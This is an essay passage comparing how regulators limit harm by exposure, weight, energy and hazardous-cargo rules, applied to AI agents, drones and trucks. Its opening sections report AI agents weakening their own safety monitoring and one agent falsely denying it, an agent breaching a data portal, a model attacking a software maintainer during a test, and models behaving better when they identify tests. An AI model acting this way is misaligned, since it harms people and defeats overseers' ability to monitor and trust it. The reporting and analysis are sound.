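Unlike trucks, AI agents build up exposure very quickly, but outsiders can't see how much. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of tasks or tool calls its agents carried out over the same months, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The 19 cases would be alarming if they came from 10,000 tasks, but might be a better record than that of human employees if they came from 10 billion.

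Driverless vehicles show why incident counts need a measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares monthly incident counts with incidents per mile driven. The count rose slightly while the rate fell, so someone with only the count would have misjudged the direction of the rate. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the miles came only from California while the incidents came from several places, so this is more an illustration than a finding.

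The number of cases is uncertain too, because OpenAI counted only the misbehaviour it detected and chose to publish. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that in two cases agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it. An agent that switches off its monitor also reduces the number of incidents on record, whereas a truck can't hide a crash. A falling count could mean that agents behave better or that they evade monitoring more often.

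Information about a case can also arrive late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Replaying the same situation

Developers can partly get around this problem by generating the exposure themselves. They can't crash a truck 3,000 times to measure a rate, but they can run an AI agent through the same simulated situation 3,000 times overnight. If it never misbehaves, the formula gives 95% confidence that its misbehavior rate in that situation is below 1 in 1,000.

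The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did something like this after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test gave the model internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute says nobody was harmed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

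Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, so a rate measured on one model poorly predicted the next model's rate. Aurora's trucks present the same difficulty, except that AI companies replace their models within months.

The newer models' output also identified the scenarios as tests more often. If a model behaves better when it identifies a scenario as a test, the lower attack rate might not hold in real use. More replays wouldn't help, because each would have the same bias. Evaluators would have to make the scenarios harder to distinguish from real work, or study what agents do in deployment, where the exposure figures are mostly private.

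### When the evidence is about capability

In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims their developers didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees as a best guess, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training. METR called the report's account of the models' behaviour "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

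METR could not say how often the models would try to do something catastrophic, so its conclusion depends mostly on how much harm they could do if they tried.

A truck's worst-case harm stays the same until someone loads more cargo, but developers raise it for AI models by deliberately making each release more capable. METR's reason for calling the risk low in July therefore gets weaker with every more capable model. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

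## Weight and impact energy as limits on harm

Like METR, drone and truck regulators often judge a system by how much harm it could do, but they can do so by weighing it. Anyone can check a machine's weight without waiting for accidents, and software updates don't change it. But weight is useful in a worst-case rule only if it closely tracks the most severe harm the machine could cause.

For machines that hurt people by hitting them, a reasonable measure of the worst impact is kinetic energy, the energy of motion:

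E = ½mv²

If the mass m is in kilograms and the speed v is in metres per second, the energy is in joules (J). An apple gains about one joule when it falls a metre. Doubling a machine's weight doubles its energy, while doubling its speed quadruples it.

| Machine | Weight | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded truck | 80,000 pounds (36,300 kg) | 29 m/s (65 mph) | 15 million J |
| Car | 1.8 tonnes | 29 m/s | 760,000 J |
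| Delivery robot | 50 kg | 1.8 m/s (4 mph) | 81 J |
| Small drone | 250 g | 19 m/s (43 mph) | 45 J |

Weight is an accurate guide to energy for the truck and the car because they travel at the same speed. The truck is 20 times heavier and carries 20 times the energy. The robot is 200 times heavier than the drone but carries less than twice the energy because it moves at walking pace. If the drone sped up to 26 m/s, it would carry more than the robot.

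### Heavier vehicles and road deaths

Impact energy overstates how much worse a heavier truck is for the people in a car it hits. If a vehicle of mass M hits a car of mass m = 1.8 tonnes head on and the two wrecks move off together, the car's velocity changes by M/(M + m) times the closing speed.

| Vehicle that hits the car | Its energy at 29 m/s | Car's change in speed, as a share of the closing speed |
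|---|---|---|
| Another 1.8-tonne car | 0.76 million J | 50% |
| 10,001-pound truck | 1.9 million J | 72% |
| 40,000-pound truck | 7.6 million J | 91% |
| 80,000-pound truck | 15 million J | 95% |

Loading a 40,000-pound truck to 80,000 pounds doubles its energy at a given speed but hardly changes how hard it hits a car. Much of the danger added by weight is already present at 10,001 pounds, where California's rules for heavy driverless vehicles begin. The truck's additional energy matters more in a pile-up, because a heavier truck can keep going through several cars.

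*Pounds That Kill* (2014), by the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer, used police reports of two-vehicle crashes in eight American states to measure how a vehicle's weight affects the risk of death in the other vehicle. After controlling for a vehicle's own weight, the risk of a death among its occupants was 40% to 50% higher if the other vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier. Three statistical methods gave similar results.

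A physics calculation gives a similar result. When two 1.8-tonne cars collide, adding 1,000 pounds to one increases the other's change in speed by about 11%. Crash researchers have a rule of thumb that the risk of death rises with the fourth power of that change, which would make the risk in the other car about 50% higher.

Anderson and Auffhammer studied vehicles that had crashed, so their result shows how weight affects severity, not how often heavy vehicles crash. It also comes mainly from passenger vehicles, and an extra 1,000 pounds on an 80,000-pound truck would make almost no difference to the car it hit. Even among passenger vehicles, weight wasn't the only factor. An earlier version of the paper found that the risk was higher still if the other vehicle was a pickup, SUV or minivan.

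The two economists also considered a tax per mile that rises with a vehicle's weight. Such a tax charges for both severity and exposure, and it increases slightly with each extra pound instead of jumping at a threshold.

### Where the 250-gram line came from

In late 2015 the FAA asked a task force to recommend which drones owners should have to register. Its 25 members included drone makers, pilots' groups and retailers, and they had less than a month. They considered limits on speed, altitude and energy but chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand. The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) explains their calculation.

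They started from research on debris from explosions, which suggested that an object carrying 80 J has a 30% chance of killing someone if it hits them on the head. They then looked for the weight at which a falling drone would carry 80 J. A falling object stops speeding up when the drag on it equals its weight:

mg = ½ρSCv²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³). The task force assumed that the drone measured 10 by 20 centimetres, so its area S was 0.02 m², and that its drag coefficient C was 0.3. Solving for v² and substituting it into the energy formula gives:

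E = m²g / (ρSC)

For 80 J, the mass is 245 grams and the speed is 25.6 m/s. The task force reported 250 grams and 25 m/s.

In this formula, the energy rises with the square of the weight, because a heavier drone of the same size also falls faster. Weight therefore predicts the danger from falling drones better than the danger from robots on a pavement, provided the drones have similar shapes. Shape makes a large difference. With a drag coefficient of 1, closer to that of a tumbling flat object, the same calculation would put the weight threshold at about 450 grams.

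#### The task force's estimate of deaths

The task force then estimated how often a 250-gram drone would kill someone on the ground.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Failures | 1 per 100 flight hours |
| Area the falling drone covers | 0.02 m² |
| People in the area | 10,000 per square mile, or 0.0039 per m² |
| Share of people outdoors and exposed | 20% |
| Chance that a hit is fatal | 30% |

Multiplying the last four inputs and dividing by 100 hours gives the number of deaths per flight hour:

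(0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one death in 21 million flight hours. The task force compared it with the actual risk in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), which was about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The drone's risk was about 1,000 times lower, and the task force judged it reasonably acceptable.

The 250 g threshold came from the 80 J figure, which measures severity, and this expected-harm estimate then served as a check on it. Weight affects the estimate mainly through the 30% chance that a hit is fatal, which can't rise above 100%. Even a drone of the same size that killed everyone it hit would cause about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 300 times below the general aviation figure.

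Stockwell and Schulman (2016), in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, argue that the estimate depends almost entirely on pilot skill and the number of people exposed. Both worked for the drone maker DJI, which had a seat on the task force and would benefit from a higher limit. They point out that the failure rate was a guess. Printers and disk drives fail once every 2,000 to 100,000 hours, so if drones are about as reliable, pilots cause most crashes. They proposed a limit of around 2 kilograms.

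Stockwell and Schulman also reported that popular small drones had flown tens of millions of hours by late 2016 without a reported death. It would take about 64 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate was below the task force's estimate. The record was encouraging, especially because many of those drones weighed well over 250 grams, but it didn't prove that the estimate was too high.

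The task force was cautious in assuming that drones would fly over a dense city, although the rules prohibited flights over unprotected people. But it left collisions between drones and aircraft out of its estimate because it had no data on them.

Some members thought 250 grams was so low that owners would have to register toys, which would make the system look silly and discourage people from complying. Others wanted to exempt no drones at all. All members agreed that the limit was for registration only, and that the FAA should not use it to restrict flights unless safety concerns required it. Regulators elsewhere soon borrowed the number anyway, and manufacturers began building drones that weigh 249 grams.

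### Four categories for flying over people

The FAA borrowed the number too. Its rule on flying over people, which took effect in 2021, covers drones under 55 pounds. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* sets out four categories:

| Category | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 g), including everything on board |
| 2 | Would injure a person less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 J) |
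| 3 | Would injure a person less severely than a rigid object that transfers 25 foot-pounds (34 J) |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate, and its approved flight manual doesn't prohibit flying over people |

Drones in the first three categories also can't have exposed blades that would cut skin. The FAA added this requirement to Category 1 after pilots' unions objected that a weight limit doesn't prevent cuts. An article on JD Supra compares the two injury limits to being hit by a baseball thrown at about 30 and 50 miles per hour.

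Category 3 drones can't fly over open-air gatherings. They can fly over other people only on closed sites where everyone knows about the drone, or if they pass over without lingering. These restrictions reduce people's exposure to make up for the higher injury limit that the FAA allows.

The limits can look inconsistent because a 250-gram drone falling at 25 m/s carries 78 J, or about 58 foot-pounds, which is more than twice the Category 3 figure. Boeing suggested that Category 1 drones also meet an injury limit of 10 foot-pounds. Another commenter suggested a speed limit of 10 to 15 miles per hour, and at 15 mph the drone would carry only about 6 J. The FAA rejected both ideas because it wanted a category that pilots could check by weighing the drone.

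The FAA also defended reusing the registration weight threshold for flights over people, noting that a second committee had considered the task force's warning and still recommended the same weight. The FAA said it would study whether to raise the limit.

### Why a drone injures less than its energy suggests

The Category 2 and 3 limits compare the injury a drone causes with the injury from a rigid object, and a drone can carry much more than 11 or 25 foot-pounds of kinetic energy without exceeding them. A steel ball barely deforms when it hits someone, so it transfers most of its energy to the person. ASSURE (2017), an FAA-funded university research alliance, reported that drones flex on impact and keep a significant part of their energy. Multirotor drones also fall more slowly than metal debris of the same mass because they have more drag.

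ASSURE carried out more than 500 impact tests and simulations between 2015 and 2019, using 16 kinds of drone along with wooden blocks and other objects. The researchers tested crash-test dummies first and then human bodies. Arterburn, Olivares and Bolte (2021) reported on the later work in *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019*.

In one of its examples, the FAA used results for the DJI Phantom 3, a drone that weighed 2.69 pounds in the tests. In a particular orientation, the drone could hit a dummy's head with 130 foot-pounds of energy, at about 17 m/s, and cause the same level of injury as a rigid object with 11 foot-pounds. It needed 220 foot-pounds, at about 22 m/s, to match a rigid object with 25.

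Inside Unmanned Systems' *Was There an Oops in the Proposed Ops Over People Rules?* compares a drone with a piece of steel of the same weight and speed. The chance of a head injury was 0.01% to 0.03% for the drone and 99% to 100% for the steel, a difference of several thousand times at the same impact energy.

The Phantom results don't establish a single safe impact energy, even for the Phantom. ASSURE found that small changes in the drone's orientation or in where it hit the skull caused large changes in the energy it transferred. A manufacturer has to account for the most likely ways its drone would fail and strike someone.

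The limits also do not set a strict ceiling on harm. When New York City asked what they would mean for infants and elderly people, the FAA replied that the 11 foot-pound figure averages the risk across different groups, so an impact that meets the limit could still injure a frail person more seriously than the average suggests.

ASSURE and several companies thought the limits were too strict because the FAA had taken them from safety standards for rigid debris at missile test ranges. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, urged the FAA to adopt 80 J, the figure in EASA's rules for one class of drone. The FAA refused because drones in that class must also meet requirements for structure, navigation and data links that don't apply to Category 2 and 3 drones.

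### What the FAA said about likelihood

Several commenters complained that the FAA had considered how badly a drone could hurt someone but not how often drones fail. Some thought failures were rare, and others thought they were common. The FAA replied that it judges reliability when it certifies an aircraft as airworthy. Most small drones don't go through that process, so the FAA considered probability of failure "a less appropriate measurement" for them than limits on injury and exposed blades. It added Category 4 for manufacturers with proof of reliability.

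A manufacturer can either show that its drone wouldn't hurt anyone badly or go through a longer process to show that it rarely fails. This is close to the mixed view.

The FAA also rejected a formula that would have combined the chance of a crash with the drone's speed, height and flight path. Officials would have had to evaluate every element for every operation. Other commenters wanted stricter rules where more people live, but the FAA decided that its limits on injury made this unnecessary.

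It still considered likelihood. It expected the chance of an injury on any one flight to be small, but acknowledged that many more flights would add some risk. It also cited the 175 waivers it had issued since 2016 for flights over people, whose holders had reported no injuries to people on the ground. That is reassuring, but calculating an accident rate would also require the number of flights.

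The rule itself still refers to probability. The eCFR's *Category 3 operations* requires manufacturers to warn the public about any safety defect that makes a drone "exceed a low probability of fatality", but doesn't give a number for "low".

### Rules that add place to weight

#### The FAA's proposal for longer flights

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, relies heavily on population density, which the FAA had declined to use for flights over people. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes five density classes, from remote areas to the downtowns of major cities.

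The heaviest drones could weigh 1,320 pounds with their payload and fly at up to 87 knots, generally below 400 feet. At that weight and speed, a drone would have about 600,000 J of kinetic energy, roughly four-fifths as much as the car on the motorway. According to DRONELIFE, lower weight limits of 55 and 110 pounds would also apply, depending on the industry and the type of authorisation.

The FAA would give permits to lower-risk operators and require higher-risk operators to hold certificates, supervising the latter more closely. Supply Chain Dive reports that a delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones weighing up to 55 pounds each, over areas up to the third population density class, which includes suburbs. The law firm Pillsbury explains that flights over the two densest classes would need a certificate.

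Population density matters under both worst-case and expected-harm rules. In the task force's formula, ten times as many people per square mile means ten times as many expected deaths. Higher density also makes the worst case more severe for a large drone, because a 1,320-pound machine that falls on a busy street can kill several people at once. The limit on fleet size restricts exposure but does not change the damage any one drone can do.

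The rules are not final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. One dispute concerns collisions with aircraft, the danger the 2015 task force left out. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on that part in January.

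#### Europe's risk assessment

European authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for their simplest rules. An international group of aviation regulators developed it. An operator first finds the ground risk class of the flight from the drone's largest dimension, its top speed and the number of people below. Part of the table in the current version looks like this:

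| Drone's size and top speed | Fewer than 50 people per km² | Fewer than 5,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, 25 m/s | 3 | 5 |
| 3 metres, 35 m/s | 4 | 6 |
| 8 metres, 75 m/s | 5 | 7 |

Each tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one. The smallest drone flown over a town is therefore in the same class as the largest one flown over farmland.

The operator can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute or flying when fewer people are outdoors. The operator then combines the resulting class with the risk of hitting other aircraft to get a level from I to VI. Higher levels require more evidence that the drone, crew and procedures are reliable. SORA is another version of the mixed view because the evidence it requires depends on exposure as well as severity.

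SORA mostly uses size instead of weight, but drones of up to 250 grams that fly no faster than 25 m/s get the lowest class wherever they fly. The American task force reported the same two numbers in 2015, but the FAA left the speed limit out of Category 1.

Population density is also a proxy. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) covers the data operators should use for these ratings. A static map gives the same figure for a stadium on match day as when it is empty, so an operator who relied on the map alone could assign a low class to a flight over a crowd.

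### Where weight misleads

A weight limit most obviously leaves out speed. American states that allow delivery robots on pavements have usually limited both weight and speed, but in very different combinations. The table shows the original limits in three state laws, with weights excluding cargo.

| State law | Weight limit | Speed limit on pavements | Energy at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 pounds | 10 mph | 227 J |
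| Washington, 2019 | 120 pounds | 6 mph | 196 J |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 pounds | 12 mph | 3,600 J |

Washington's robots could weigh more than twice as much as Virginia's and still carry less energy. Pennsylvania also allowed its robots to travel at 25 mph on roads. At that speed, a 550-pound robot carries about 15,600 J, more than four times as much as the same robot on the pavement.

A drone's location matters most when it is near an aircraft. If an airliner flying at 250 knots hits a hovering 250-gram drone, the collision energy is about 2,100 J, around 27 times the drone's energy when it falls. Nearly all of the impact speed comes from the airliner, so the drone's own speed makes little difference.

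Drones have hit planes in flight. Aviation Today's *ASSURE Quadcopter Wing Impact* (2017) shows a test of a drone hitting a wing, and reports that a drone had struck the wing of a Beechcraft King Air in Canada the month before. In January 2025 a drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, putting it out of service for several days. The worst harm from such an accident could come from a fire that the grounded plane wasn't there to fight. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a process that would let the operators of certain fixed sites request a ban on drones nearby, which would directly restrict where drones can fly.

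Weight limits also don't account for someone taking control of the machine. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep on a motorway through its internet connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker can choose the speed, place and moment of a crash, and so can deliberately create the catastrophic combinations that rarely occur by accident. A weight limit still caps the energy of each machine at a given speed, but one software flaw could give an attacker control of many machines at once. A thousand hijacked cars at 29 m/s would carry as much energy as 50 fully loaded trucks. The proposed limit of 100 drones per delivery permit would help, because it also caps the number an attacker could reach through one company.

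Finally, weight limits differ in whether they count the payload. The FAA counts everything on board towards the 250 grams, but the three state laws count only the robot. Virginia's original limit would therefore treat a 50-pound robot carrying 100 pounds of groceries as a 50-pound robot, although it has three times as much energy as it does empty at the same speed. Counting the payload doesn't solve the problem completely. ASSURE warned that payloads can be more hazardous than the drone itself, because they are stiffer and have less drag. And if the payload can burn, explode or poison people, the energy of the impact may be the smallest part of the danger, and a weight limit doesn't account for the rest.

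## Quantity and type of hazardous material as limits on harm

American law has sorted dangerous cargo by type and quantity for more than a century. Together these limit how much damage a release could do, regardless of who is driving or how good their record is. Hazardous-materials law is therefore one of the oldest examples of regulating by worst-case harm, although a few of its rules also depend on probability and accident records.

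### Which trucks need a placard

Federal placarding rules, as published in the eCFR's *General placarding requirements*, divide dangerous materials between two tables:

- **Table 1** includes the most dangerous explosives, poison gases, and substances that react dangerously with water. A truck carrying any amount of these needs a placard.
- **Table 2** includes flammable liquids and gases, corrosives, and most other dangerous materials. A truck carrying these in drums or other small packages needs a placard once the packages weigh 1,001 pounds in total.

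A container that can hold more than 119 gallons of liquid counts as bulk, and a bulk container needs a placard for any quantity of hazardous material. A petrol tanker therefore always needs one.

Suppose a truck leaves a warehouse with 600 pounds of solvent and 300 pounds of acid, all in drums. The table shows what happens as the load changes.

| Load | Weight of Table 2 materials | Placards |
|---|---|---|
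| 600 lb of solvent and 300 lb of acid | 900 lb | None |
| The same, plus 200 lb of an oxidiser | 1,100 lb | One for each material, or a single DANGEROUS placard |
| The same, but with 2,300 lb of solvent | 2,800 lb | FLAMMABLE for the solvent, and either DANGEROUS or separate placards for the rest |
| The first load, plus 50 lb of calcium carbide | 900 lb | DANGEROUS WHEN WET |

The third load needs its own FLAMMABLE placard because the truck picked up at least 2,205 pounds of one category at one place. In the fourth load, the 50 pounds of calcium carbide, a solid that gives off flammable gas when wet, need a placard because calcium carbide is in Table 1, but the 900 pounds of solvent and acid still don't.

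Probability affects which table a material is in. Some blasting agents could explode all at once, but they are so insensitive that this is very unlikely in normal transport, so the government put them in Table 2. A truck can carry 1,000 pounds of them in bags without a placard, while a single pound of dynamite requires one. A strict worst-case rule would put these blasting agents in Table 1 with dynamite.

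### What the placard triggers

The driver of a placarded vehicle of any size needs a commercial licence with a hazardous-materials endorsement, which requires a written test and a federal security check. The driver must also keep away from crowds, tunnels and heavily populated areas unless there is no practicable alternative. A truck carrying the most dangerous explosives needs a written route plan, and someone must attend the truck at all times.

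The required insurance depends on the cargo and its container, not directly on the placard. Companies that haul ordinary freight for hire in heavy trucks across state lines need at least $750,000 of liability coverage. The minimum is $1 million for most hazardous cargo and $5 million for the most dangerous loads, such as flammable gas in bulk.

Some duties apply only to certain hazardous loads. Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA seeks renewal of hazardous materials shipment tracking requirements* that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, wanted to keep requiring carriers of some materials to maintain tracking and communication records. Many placarded trucks also have to stop at railway crossings, but the Department of Transportation wants to end that duty for buses and some hazardous loads, according to Chemello (2026) in *U.S. DOT Argues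 Buses And Vehicles Carrying (Some) Hazardous Materials...*.

At the 1,001-pound threshold, one more pound can require a different driver and a different route, so firms have a reason to split or shrink their loads.

### Chemical plants and their neighbours

A chemical plant stays in one place, so regulators can assess whether its worst accident would reach nearby homes and schools. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this under 40 CFR Part 68, which covers sites that keep more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process. The threshold is 500 pounds for phosgene, 2,500 pounds for chlorine, and 10,000 pounds for flammable gases such as propane (unless the site uses the gas as fuel).

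Every covered site must calculate a worst-case release, and the regulations prescribe most of the assumptions. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that everything in the largest vessel escapes within 10 minutes into still air, which keeps the cloud together. For a flammable gas, the operator assumes that the whole amount forms a cloud and explodes. The operator can lower the estimate to account for walls and other passive barriers, but not for valves or sprinklers, because they might fail to operate.

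The calculation gives the distance at which the harm falls to a set level. For an explosion, that level is a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows and damage houses. EPA guidance offers a simple formula for the distance D in metres:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H / 4,680)^(1/3)

Here W is the weight of the gas in kilograms, H is the energy it releases when it burns (about 46,300 kilojoules per kilogram for propane), and 4,680 is the corresponding figure for TNT. The 0.1 is the assumed share of the energy that goes into the blast. For 10,000 pounds of propane, D is about 280 metres. Eight times as much propane would only double the distance, because the distance grows with the cube root of the weight.

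#### The lightest level of regulation

The EPA sorts covered processes into three programs, and Program 1 has the lightest duties. According to the eCFR's *Applicability*, a process has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- In the past five years, no accidental release has caused a death, an injury, or an environmental clean-up outside the site.
- The worst-case release would not reach any "public receptor", a term that covers places such as homes, schools, workplaces and parks.
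- The operator has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

A good result on one condition can't make up for a bad result on another, though it could in an expected-harm calculation. If a plant's worst-case release would reach a nearby school, the plant can't qualify no matter how many years it has gone without an accident. A plant in a desert can't qualify if a release injured a passing driver three years ago.

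If even a worst-case release can't reach the neighbours, they should have no injuries to report, so the five-year record mainly helps catch mistakes in the worst-case calculation and harms it leaves out. For example, the definition of a public receptor doesn't mention roads, so the calculation may miss injuries to people travelling on them.

A process with a 1-in-10 chance of a harmful release each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one, so a clean five-year record is weak evidence of safety on its own. The record also excludes deaths among the plant's own workers unless they happen offsite. EPA's *Program 1 Five-year Accident History and Hazard Assessment Differences* distinguishes this test from the accident history that sites must also document.

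Under EPA guidance, a whole process goes into a higher program if any section of it fails the conditions. Program 3, the strictest, applies to processes covered by the federal workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals and to certain industries, such as oil refining. The EPA chose those industries partly because of their record of serious accidents, so expected harm also influenced the classification. The remaining processes go into Program 2. Amendments have renumbered the regulation without updating its cross-references, so the current definitions of Programs 2 and 3 point to paragraphs about deadlines instead of the conditions above.

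Program 1 would be hard to apply to trucks. A tanker carrying 40,000 pounds of propane has a worst-case distance of about 445 metres by the same formula, and it exposes every house on its route to that danger. Truck regulators can't compare the danger with one fixed set of neighbours, so they limit the route and control the load.

### Whether hazardous loads crash less often

The research organisation Battelle compared hazardous and ordinary truckloads in *Comparative Risks of Hazardous Materials and Non-Hazardous Materials Truck Shipment Accidents/Incidents* (2001), a report for the truck regulator, FMCSA. Battelle estimated yearly accidents from federal and state databases and calculated their cost, counting $2.8 million per death and $200,000 per injury, plus property damage, clean-up, traffic delays and other costs.

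| Cargo | Placard rule | Accidents per million miles | Accident cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary freight | None | 0.73 | $0.25 |
| All hazardous cargo | Varies | 0.32 | $0.13 |
| Most dangerous explosives | Any quantity | 0.62 | $0.42 |
| Poison gas | Any quantity | 0.24 | $0.13 |
| Flammable liquids | 1,001 lb, or any bulk load | 0.50 | $0.22 |
| Corrosives | 1,001 lb, or any bulk load | 0.13 | $0.05 |
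| Miscellaneous (Class 9) | None within the US | 0.72 | $0.31 |

Hazardous loads had 56% fewer accidents per mile than ordinary freight. Their accidents cost only slightly more on average, $414,000 against $340,000, because most of the cost came from people hurt in the collision, not from the cargo. About 60% of the cost of hazardous-cargo road accidents came from crashes in which no cargo escaped.

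Shipments of the explosives crashed 15% less often than ordinary freight, but their accident costs per mile were 71% higher because their accidents were so much worse. Expected harm therefore also supports strict rules for them, although the figures rest on only about 14 accidents a year. The two approaches conflict on poison gas, which needs a placard at any quantity but had about half the accident costs per mile of ordinary freight. Miscellaneous hazardous cargo, which needs no placard for domestic transport, had more than twice the accident costs per mile of poison gas.

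These averages might leave out a disaster too rare to appear in the data, so Battelle added an allowance based on 50 years of severe accidents. Such a disaster can change the average very little. In 1978 an overfilled tanker of propylene exploded beside a campsite in Spain and killed more than 200 people. At Battelle's values, 200 deaths would cost $560 million. One such accident in the United States every 50 years would add about $11 million a year, or 1%, to the cost of hazardous-cargo accidents on the road.

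#### The problem with the mileage

Nobody recorded how far trucks drove with hazardous cargo. Battelle worked it out from the weight of goods shipped and the average weight of a shipment, assuming that each truck carried two shipments. If trucks carrying corrosives really carried four, they would have driven half as many miles, and their accident rate would double to 0.26. That is still 64% below the rate for ordinary freight. (The report gives 40%, which looks like a slip.)

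Battelle thought the overall gap was real because hazardous mileage would have to be half of Battelle's estimate to close it, and no survey had found a share that small. FMCSA's *Hazardous Materials Risk Assessment*, a 2002 summary, was more cautious and said more rigorous comparisons would have to wait for better mileage data.

A later FMCSA analysis gives a reason to doubt the size of the gap. It found that trucks with hazardous cargo made up 4.4% of trucks in nonfatal crashes from 1996 to 2000, or about 4,290 trucks a year, whereas Battelle had estimated only 2,484 hazardous accidents a year in total. The two studies may have defined a hazardous load differently.

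If the 4.4% figure is right, the conclusion depends on hazardous loads' share of truck miles, and Battelle's report contains several estimates of that share.

| Hazardous share of truck traffic | Source of the share | Hazardous crash rate compared with other trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Battelle's own mileage figures | About the same |
| 5% | Several earlier surveys | 13% lower |
| 7.2% | Trucks checked in a 1996 national survey | 41% lower |

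Hazardous loads probably don't crash more often than other loads. Battelle found that they crashed 56% less often per mile, but that gap may be much too large. A later analysis found that hazardous loads had accounted for less than 5% of crashes for about two decades. Battelle's estimate still seems to be the regulator's most recent per-mile comparison.

### Did the rules make the loads safer?

Battelle suggested that "perhaps" the special trucking rules and the extra care taken by carriers and shippers had reduced the accident rate. That is plausible, because drivers of placarded trucks must be checked more thoroughly and the trucks have to avoid some of the most difficult roads.

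But the carriers also differ in size. Moses and Savage (1993), in *Characteristics of Motor Carriers of Hazardous Materials*, used a database of 75,000 federal safety audits and found that firms hauling hazardous materials drove five times as many miles a year as other firms. Large firms can more easily afford training and maintenance and have more to lose from an expensive accident, so they might have crashed less often even without the rules.

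Crash rates for different types of cargo give mixed evidence on whether the rules work. In Battelle's figures, trucks carrying miscellaneous hazardous cargo, which needs no placard, crashed about as often as trucks carrying ordinary freight. This fits the idea that the rules work. But trucks carrying the most dangerous explosives, which have some of the strictest rules, crashed more often than those carrying corrosives or flammable liquids. These comparisons also depend on the guess about shipments per truck. A better test would compare similar trucks from the same firms carrying just under and just over 1,001 pounds.

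If the rules caused the lower accident rate for hazardous loads, that rate isn't a reason to remove them. If they didn't, regulators may have concentrated on firms that were already careful. Battelle estimated that ordinary truck accidents cost $43.1 billion a year and accidents involving hazardous loads cost $1.1 billion. Cutting the ordinary total by 2.5% would have saved about as much as preventing every hazardous accident.

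This suggests that regulators should try some of the same measures on ordinary trucks, as Battelle proposed. I don't think it makes the hazardous-cargo rules a mistake, because they may cost little relative to the harm they prevent and they apply to a small part of the industry.

### Great potential harm and liability without fault

Courts have faced a similar choice when deciding who pays after an accident. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting.

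In January 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics, in a freight yard near Chicago. According to Moran, the district judge in the later lawsuit, 2,000 to 4,000 gallons spilled and about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. The state ordered a clean-up that cost the yard's operator, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, nearly $1 million. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical, and Moran held the manufacturer strictly liable.

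The Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed this in *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990). American courses on accident law now routinely teach Judge Richard Posner's opinion, according to the law professor Sykes (2007).

Posner treated negligence as the normal rule and looked for a reason to depart from it. Courts often use a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose inspecting a valve costs $60 and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million spill. The expected harm is $100, so a careful shipper inspects the valve. If the cargo could do $10 million of damage with the same probability, the shipper should take precautions costing up to $1,000. Negligence therefore already requires more care when the potential harm is larger.

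When accidents would happen even with reasonable care, strict liability gives a company an added reason to move the activity, replace the material, or do less of it, because the company has to pay for those accidents. Posner thought this didn't apply to the acrylonitrile leak, because the chemical hadn't corroded through the tank. Someone had probably failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, and ordinary care would have prevented the leak.

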